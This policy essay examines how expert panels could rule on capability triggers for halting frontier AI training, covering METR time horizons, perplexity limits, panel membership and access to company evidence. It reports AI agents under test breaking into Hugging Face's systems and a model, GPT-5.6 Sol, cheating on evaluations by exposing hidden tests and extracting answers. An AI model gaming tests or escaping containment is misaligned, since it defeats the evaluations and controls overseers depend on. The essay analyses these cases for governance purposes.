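# Scientific expert panels as the body that rules on AI halt triggers

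## What a trigger ruling is, and which panels are proposed as models

A conditional halt is an agreement to stop training frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, if a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. The triggers discussed here are capability thresholds, which are stated levels of what an AI system can do, such as breaking into a well-defended company network with no human help. Someone has to decide when a system has reached the threshold, and that decision in effect stops the training.

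Most of the candidates for deciding whether an AI halt trigger has been met have a stake in the ruling. A developer that has spent heavily on a training run would prefer a ruling that it has not been met, while competitors, and governments whose own firms have fallen behind, might welcome a ruling that it has. Scientists who work for neither side seem the natural choice, and three existing efforts serve as models for organising them: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the International AI Safety Report, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

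Triggers of this kind had been proposed by 2024, when a group of AI scientists that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio asked governments for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development of exceptionally capable systems, according to the summary in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. Even an automatic policy would depend on human judgment, because no instrument directly measures whether a model can break into a network. People design the tests, run them, and argue about what the results mean.

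### Assessing, ruling and deciding

An assessment, a ruling and a decision are three separate steps between a test result and a stopped training run. An assessment is a report on the state of the evidence. It need not give a yes-or-no answer, and its writers may conclude that the experts disagree. A ruling is a yes-or-no finding on whether a system has met the trigger. A decision is a choice about what to do next, such as halting, carrying on or calling a meeting.

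The UN panel has already assessed an AI incident without ruling on it. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The panel published a brief on the breach on 21 September, along with a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping this one incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. This is a sensible position for scientists to take on the evidence, but an official in charge of a halt agreement would still not know from the brief whether to stop anything.

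A panel can wrongly rule that a system crossed the threshold (a false alarm) or wrongly rule that it did not (a missed crossing). An assessment can describe both possibilities without choosing between them, but a panel that must rule on a given day has to accept some chance of one error or the other.

Governments sometimes perform all three acts at once. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how it could be reviewed. The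 order restricted access to finished models rather than training, but a halt would raise the same questions. If the same body weighs the evidence and picks the response, outsiders have a hard time telling which it did first.

Separating the finding from the decision puts scientists in an awkward position, though. In climate policy, experts report first and governments decide afterwards, so the experts can fairly say that they leave policy alone. With a conditional halt, governments decide in advance what will happen if the panel finds that the trigger has been met. A panel that kept strictly to the question and recommended nothing could therefore still stop a multi-billion-dollar training run.

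### The three model panels

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC, the oldest of these panels, in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The governments elect a bureau of scientists, which picks several hundred volunteer authors for a full round of reports, mostly from nominees of governments and observer organisations. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the panel. The IPCC's governing principles require it to stay neutral on policy, and its member governments approve the summary of each report line by line before publication. The panel has also declined to rule on a threshold. The UN climate convention of 1992 commits its parties to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. In its 2001 synthesis report, the IPCC said that science can inform the question of what counts as dangerous, but that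 the answer is a value judgement for social and political processes.

The International AI Safety Report is a publication with no treaty or UN resolution behind it. It came out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present backed a shared report on the state of the science. Bengio, a prominent Canadian AI researcher, chairs it, and the UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts worked on each, with an advisory panel nominated by some thirty countries and several international organisations. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks that follow, and how well known safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations. Governments can comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final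 text.

The UN panel is the newest and, on paper, the most representative. UN member states promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025, according to the home page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The Secretary-General proposed a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel must deliver one report a year to the UN, may add thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, and covers only the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* states that the panel "will not set rules,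 enforce standards or prescribe policy". But its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, a freedom that the IPCC lacks.

Two of those limits would matter a good deal for a halt. The panel's remit excludes the military domain, but a capability worth a trigger, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, is likely to interest armies as well. The panel's task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, while a ruling on a new model would have to rest on fresh test results, many of them unpublished and held by the company that built the model.

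The panel's first product was a preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, which covered seven domains from the science of AI to child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the members noted that governments need good evidence before they regulate AI, but that if they wait until the evidence is beyond doubt, it may be too late to use it. This is a fair argument for setting a trigger early, while people can still agree on what would count as crossing it. However, the panel might have to rule on whether the trigger has been crossed while the evidence is still unclear.

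It is uncertain whether a body like this could also rule on triggers. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the meeting point of science and policy as a "fragile equilibrium" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026. Governments want assessments attuned to political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. He was discussing assessments, and the political pressure on a panel would presumably be much stronger if its ruling could stop a company's or a country's most valuable project.

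### Why the question is live

On the day the UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement by national leaders published on the Finnish presidency's website. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

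The statement's own list had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland (where both the president and the prime minister signed), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The statement remained open to new names, so a late signature or an error could explain the difference. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

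The first two absences matter most. In a podcast interview before a UN summit in November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that people talking about frontier models usually mean a few labs in the United States or China (Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). An institution that only the September signatories joined would therefore rule mostly on systems outside its members' territory.

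The statement also asks for less than a conditional halt. If systems crossed a threshold, states would meet and would still have to decide what to do. The statement binds nobody, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Stubb was a little firmer in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a Finnish-language release of the same day, where he urged member states to act so that such institutions come to exist. But a promise to meet when systems cross a threshold works only if somebody finds that they have crossed it, and the leaders did not say who that would be.

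Three weeks later, on 13 October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of carrying out cyberattacks. They wanted developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and proposed a registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). As reported, they did not ask for a halt to training. Their proposal would still need a ruling of some kind, because someone has to decide which models the standards cover.

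The signatories conceded that better security practice could have prevented some of the recent incidents. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, quotes their phrase "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Their concession illustrates why any trigger has to distinguish hazard, the capacity to cause harm, from risk, the likelihood of harm in actual conditions. If OpenAI had sealed its test environment properly, its agents would have been just as capable but would probably have harmed nobody, so the hazard would have been the same and the risk much lower. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and did not sign, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Because a capability threshold measures hazard, he could accept a finding that a model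 had crossed one and still reject the halt.

On 9 November the French presidency published a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing and to shut down their systems when things go wrong. The shutdown promise also has a trigger, but that trigger is a malfunction, so a model that crossed a capability threshold without malfunctioning would not set it off. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

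On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a special summit in Barbados that the world needs an international framework for AI risks with credible, independent oversight (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He wanted states to agree on it by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Two days later, a General Assembly committee voted on a much more modest text affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The EU may have objected to a clause that news reports didn't mention, so its objection need not contradict von der Leyen's signature in September.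 But if states are this divided over the UN as a place to discuss AI, a UN body whose finding could stop a training run is some way off.

### What a ruling would need

None of the three model panels has the power to rule on a trigger. The IPCC must stay neutral on policy and has declined to say what level of climate change is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report cannot legally bind anyone. The UN panel chooses its own subjects, so it could publish a brief on whether a model had reached a given level, but no state would have to treat that brief as more than an assessment. The Scientific Panel under the EU's AI Act comes closer, since it can send the EU's AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning of systemic risk, but others would still make the decision.

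States could of course write a halt agreement that names a panel's finding as the condition. The panel would then need to get through a series of steps, and a failure at any one of them would spoil the ruling:

1. Somebody has to write a question that a panel can answer with yes or no. "Is this model dangerous?" will not do.
2. Somebody has to choose the members and get them the evidence, much of which sits inside the companies whose models they would judge.
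3. The members have to reach a joint judgement when they disagree, probably in the form of a probability.
4. The panel has to turn that probability into a yes or a no, which means settling beforehand how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed crossing.
5. Governments will want to see the text before it comes out, and the agreement has to say whether they may change it.
6. All of this has to happen while the answer still matters, and assessment panels usually take a year or more over a report.

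Other fields offer some evidence on how such panels hold up under pressure. Expert committees already give contested yes-or-no findings in emergencies, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances by whether they can cause cancer, has faced sustained attack for its classifications. Once a panel has ruled, two further questions arise: what happens if a government or company ignores the finding, and whether a few dozen unelected scientists should hold this power at all.

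## Writing a question that a panel can answer

The states in a halt agreement might, for example, settle on the trigger "a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours". The 50% time horizon is an existing measure of the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The panel would rule on whether a model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 24 working hours, or three ordinary working days.

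Two competent panels could test the same model in the same week and reach opposite rulings on this seemingly yes-or-no question, because its nine words leave out most of what the panels would have to agree on. Each might then accuse the other of bad science, when they had only read the question differently.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Skilled people first work through a large set of tasks, and METR rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes them. The model then attempts the same tasks. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on over 100 coding tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

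METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a skilled person needs for it, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which this chance is exactly one half. The chance falls gradually past that point. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would still complete about a third of 24-hour tasks.

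A time horizon is measured in the hours a human would need for a task, so a model with a 24-hour horizon need not run for 24 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) corrects the common misreading that it must.

The long end of the curve is based on few tasks, because people rarely have days to spare for a test. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Our 24-hour trigger was therefore above the range that the only available test could measure reliably.

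### One model, three answers

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had run in its standard test setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another the model extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

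METR tried three ways of scoring these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Estimate of at least 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Every row uses the same model and answers, and only the scoring rule changes. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months. At that pace, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes about ten months, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about a year and a half. A halt could come that much sooner or later depending on a scoring rule that the trigger doesn't specify.

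None of the three rules is obviously right. METR's standard rule makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model can do without cheating, but a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it, so the rule can understate ability. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding a hole in the test, which is a real skill but weak evidence that a model can do a three-day engineering job. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains why the upper end of the interval is more than five working years.

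METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, but it did reach a judgement on a different question. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also believed that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. A panel could make the same kind of judgement if its question let it weigh all the evidence, but a panel bound to the 24-hour trigger would have to pick a row of the table.

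### What the drafters have to settle

A panel asked to rule on whether a company has crossed a safety threshold would need to know which models count before it looked at any data. A model can have more than one version. OpenAI, for example, gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards. Companies also have unreleased models, and leaving these out can change a finding. In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025. Anthropic's own document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9, mainly because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the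 study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

The question needs to name the task, because the same model might meet the 24-hour trigger on software tasks and miss it on research tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's next round of evaluations. Some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

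The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy problems that a computer can mark. He has a point about how benchmarks select tasks, but company data are selective too, since employees choose which jobs to hand to a model. The drafters of a trigger have to decide which kind of work worries them and name it.

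The drafters must specify a success rate, because a horizon at 50% success is much longer than one at 80%, the level Naam uses for his comparison with OpenAI's internal data. They must also say whether the best estimate has to reach 24 hours or the panel has to be confident that the true value does. The best estimate under METR's standard rule was 11.3 hours and the interval ran up to 40, so a crossing was unlikely but not ruled out. The drafters therefore also have to decide how probable a crossing must be before the panel answers yes.

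**The scoring rule.** This covers cheating, and also partial successes, crashes and runs in which the model refuses the task.

A model's score depends on testing conditions such as its tools, how much computing it may use on each attempt, and whether its safeguards are on. A trigger meant to measure hazard rather than risk would call for testing with safeguards off. Instructions matter too. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

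The question needs a date because a time horizon belongs to a model tested at a certain time with a certain version of the tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that holds up, our trigger would already have fired on the new tasks, but METR could hardly have detected this with the old ones.

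With these points settled, the trigger gets a good deal longer:

> On the date of testing, the developer's most capable version of the model, released or not, has a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours of skilled-human working time with its safeguards off. Testers use version X of a named set of software tasks, a named set of tools and a stated limit on computing per attempt. They count any run that breaks a task's rules as a failure. The panel rules on the best estimate of the time horizon.

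Some of these choices are debatable, and a government might well want cheating scored differently. But it would argue about that before the test, without knowing whose model the result would halt.

### A limit on perplexity

Another option is to choose a simpler measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

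A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Testers give it a text that it has not seen in training and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of t tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/t) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token t)]

Perplexity is e raised to this number, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%.

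Pachocki argues for using perplexity because new abilities have appeared as it fell. OpenAI had been posing open mathematics problems to its models for over a year, and groundbreaking results began at a perplexity of about 0.76, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

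On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ". The post favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set capability thresholds. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The post acknowledges that interpreting such standards will take some judgement.

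The posts propose a measure, but neither gives a number for the limit. Pachocki did not say when the limit might take effect, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted. He also did not specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

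Still, the ruler would have advantages for a panel. It requires no human volunteers and no rule about cheating on tasks. Testers can also use it during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, which is a large advantage if the purpose is to stop training. A time horizon, by contrast, describes a model that is more or less finished.

Log-perplexity can mislead a panel that compares two laboratories, because developers cut text into tokens in different ways and the same passage can have a different t for each model. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes this problem. Suppose laboratory A's system cuts a text of 1,000 bytes into 250 tokens and laboratory B's cuts it into 200, and both models assign the text the same probability, with a total loss of 200. A's log-perplexity is 200/250 = 0.80 and B's is 200/200 = 1.00. If the limit were 0.90, the panel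 would stop A and let B continue, although the two models predict the text equally well. A developer near the limit could raise its score, and so look weaker, by switching to longer tokens.

The standard fix is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. In bits per byte, both models score 200 / (1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, kept the token vocabulary the same where possible and used bits per byte elsewhere. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that laboratories may need to do the same. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's figure because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

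A question that uses bits per byte must also specify the test text. OpenAI's test text comes from its internal codebase, so it would probably understate the capability of a rival's model trained mostly on other material. If the panel published a common text, developers could train on it, deliberately or not, and their scores would improve without their models becoming more capable. The panel would need to keep its own text secret and replace it occasionally.

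A bigger objection is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, makes models much more capable without lowering perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*. Zvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A panel ruling on perplexity alone would have found almost no change over that period, even though reasoning models arrived during it.

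Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger jumps in ability as models approach it, so a limit that looks cautious could come too late. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, but those would bring back the arguments about tasks and scoring that perplexity was supposed to avoid. A panel could rule on a perplexity limit fairly easily, though the limit would be hard to justify. The 24-hour trigger is closer to what people worry about, but much harder to rule on. On present evidence, perplexity looks more useful as an early warning that a panel should start testing than as the trigger itself.

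### Checking a trigger before states rely on it

Whoever drafts a trigger can check whether it is answerable by asking:

1. Could two teams that have never spoken run the same test from the text alone? The nine-word trigger fails here. The long version comes close, once somebody fills in the names and limits.
2. Does the threshold lie within the range that the test can measure? In June, 24 hours did not.
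3. Is the usual uncertainty small enough for a model near the threshold to get a clear answer? An interval of 5 to 40 hours is far too wide. Lowering the threshold to 12 hours would have brought it within METR's range, but GPT-5.6 Sol would still have straddled it.
4. Could a developer change the result without changing what the model can do? Longer tokens would do this to raw perplexity.
5. Has anybody tried the question on older models, and do the answers look sensible? A trial on GPT-5.2 would have exposed the gap in a perplexity limit.
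6. Does the text say who runs the test, who verifies it, and who may replace it when models outgrow it?

Even when a panel can rule on a trigger, its ruling can still be disputed. Famine classification uses numerical thresholds agreed beforehand, and governments still dispute the findings, but they have to challenge the evidence rather than the thresholds.

If a trigger fails these checks before the agreement takes effect, the panel should send it back with its reasons and a proposed rewording. A flaw is harder to handle when it appears during a live case, as it did for METR when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The panel should then say that it cannot answer the question as written and publish the result under each reasonable reading, rather than quietly choosing one. By that stage everybody can see which scoring rule gives which answer, so choosing a rule would in effect decide the case.

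The agreement has to say what happens when the panel cannot answer. If "cannot answer" counts as no, training continues, so a developer gains when its model spoils the test, and a model that cheats constantly could keep its own training going. If it counts as yes, any broken test stops a training run, which gives rivals a reason to break tests. A better default might be a short pause of fixed length while the panel retests under repaired wording. The pause would set the developer back much less than a full halt, but would still give it a good reason to help fix the test.

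## Choosing the members and getting them the evidence

Even the long version of the 24-hour trigger needs people who can apply it and can tell a genuine success on a three-day task from a cheated one. Most people who do this every day either work for the companies that build the models or test models under agreements with them. Those companies also hold the unreleased models and many of the test records. If a halt agreement excludes everyone with ties to the companies, the panel will therefore lack much of the expertise it needs, and if the agreement also gives the panel no access to the models and records, it will lack the evidence too.

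The UN lets people with industry ties join its panel if they disclose them, but it gives the panel no power to demand information. The EU bans members of its Scientific Panel from having current industry ties and gives the panel a narrow legal route to company documents.

### Disclosure at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to disclose every financial, professional and personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not stop employees of AI companies from joining, and the panel says its members' backgrounds include the private sector. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and it bars UN staff.

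Disclosure keeps the pool of experts wide. But two employees of the same AI company could in principle sit on the panel, and the resolution does not require them to step aside when their employer's model comes up. This hardly matters for an annual report on the whole field, but it would matter a great deal for a yes-or-no finding on one company's training run, where a member who owned shares in a rival would also have a stake in the answer.

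The nationality cap prevents any country from dominating, but it also limits the panel's expertise. The United States and China, where most frontier laboratories are, can have at most four of the 40 seats between them. Members chosen for hands-on knowledge of current models would also have to work hard to keep it up to date over a three-year term. If time horizons kept doubling at their recent pace of about once every four months, they would double nine times in that period.

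The Secretary-General drew up the list after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's own digital office, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States also complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

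Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, citing his links with Russian state institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39 candidates. States that accept a whole list find it harder to disown the panel later, but a halt agreement would probably need a way to challenge individual members before they rule on anything.

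### A ban on company ties in the EU

The European Commission appoints the members of the EU's panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If suitable candidates apply, the panel must include one to three members from each country in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves up to twelve seats for other nationalities. The Commission's list shows that eleven of those seats are filled, two by Americans and one by a Chinese member.

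The regulation also says that no member may work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the term, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) dropped that qualification and ruled out any employment or contract with a provider from the day of application. The difference matters because "provider of an AI system" covers far more than the frontier laboratories. Under the regulation, a professor with a contract to advise a small medical-software firm might be acceptable, but under the call she would have to give it up before applying.

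The ban removes the most obvious conflict, a member ruling on their own employer. It also excludes everybody now working on frontier models at a company, and it may exclude some independent testers. EU law obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On a literal reading, the ban disqualifies an outside expert who signs a contract with a provider to do this testing. Experts whose organisation holds the contract may escape the ban, since it concerns the expert's own ties.

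Past ties must be disclosed but do not automatically bar an applicant. Applicants must declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a member. Allowing former employees to serve seems a sensible compromise, because they know how a laboratory tests its models and no longer depend on it for a salary. Some may still own shares, though, which the public declarations should show.

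In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the European Commission announced the appointments and said that the members had experience in frontier AI, technical auditing and industry. Most of them work in universities. One member, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. His presence on all three suggests that the pool of experts is small, and it means that agreement between two of these panels would be a weaker check than it looks.

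The EU panel has a different weakness in its closeness to the regulator. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules, and the AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which also manages conflicts of interest. Members receive pay only for tasks the AI Office requests, so those who start work on a qualified alert themselves would apparently be unpaid. A panel that ruled on halts would need a budget that covered its work regardless of who initiated it.

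### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the UN panel released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown that it was independent of industry or states. The preliminary report named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology sector) but gave no amounts or conditions. It included no declarations of members' interests, and it noted that "no member endorses every point" without showing where the members disagreed.

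They pointed out that governments appoint the members and that the panel reports on a political calendar it does not control. The secretariat sits inside the UN's digital office, which has its own policy aims. They also thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's text and whether the panel set its own agenda.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already answered part of this criticism in its FAQ, which states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. The panel's choice of the Hugging Face breach as the subject of its September brief also suggests that it has some control over its agenda. These points largely answer the concern about filtering. On industry, the panel says only that members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, an arrangement that Tucker and colleagues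 consider inadequate.

They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel, and they do not doubt its members' integrity. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea. They want detailed public declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when members step aside, and pooled funding so that no single government's money pays for a particular piece of work. The EU already publishes declarations for 60 people, so the UN could do it for 40.

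Their remaining complaint is about evidence. The UN report warned that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including for its estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. The 24-hour trigger rests on the same kind of estimate. Even a panel of 40 members with no company ties could therefore still depend on the companies for its facts.

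### The EU panel's route to company information

The EU panel can ask for information that a company has not published, by a procedure set out in the 2025 regulation:

1. The Commission, after consulting the panel's chair, appoints a member as rapporteur, the person who leads a task, and may appoint two contributors to help.
2. At least a third of the members, 20 if the panel is full, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
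3. The rapporteur shows that the panel cannot do the task without the information, and that the request goes no further than necessary.
4. The AI Office weighs the request against the company's trade secrets and decides within two weeks of receiving it complete. If it asks for more detail, the request does not count as complete until the rapporteur supplies it.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the company. If it refuses, it has to give the panel its reasons.
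6. The rapporteur signs a declaration on how the panel will use the information and describes how it will be kept confidential. The AI Office can still refuse access at this point if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. Up to three of the 60 members would see the evidence, but an alert needs the votes of a majority of members, so the rest would have to trust their colleagues' summary. That may be acceptable for a warning that the AI Office will examine anyway, but it is a poor basis for a ruling that stops a training run.

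The two-week limit covers only the AI Office's decision. The Commission then has to issue the request and set the company a deadline, and the regulation gives the panel no way to appeal a refusal. But a developer that ignores a request, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can appoint panel members to do the testing. Their tests may help a panel more than the developer's documents, because they would produce new results that the developer had not selected.

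The EU procedure might not apply to a model in training. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models that companies are still testing. A Commission official has said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The long version of the 24-hour trigger covers unreleased models because a halt is meant to come before any escape. A halt agreement would have to create its own right of access, starting well before release.

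### What the EU panel did after the summer's incidents

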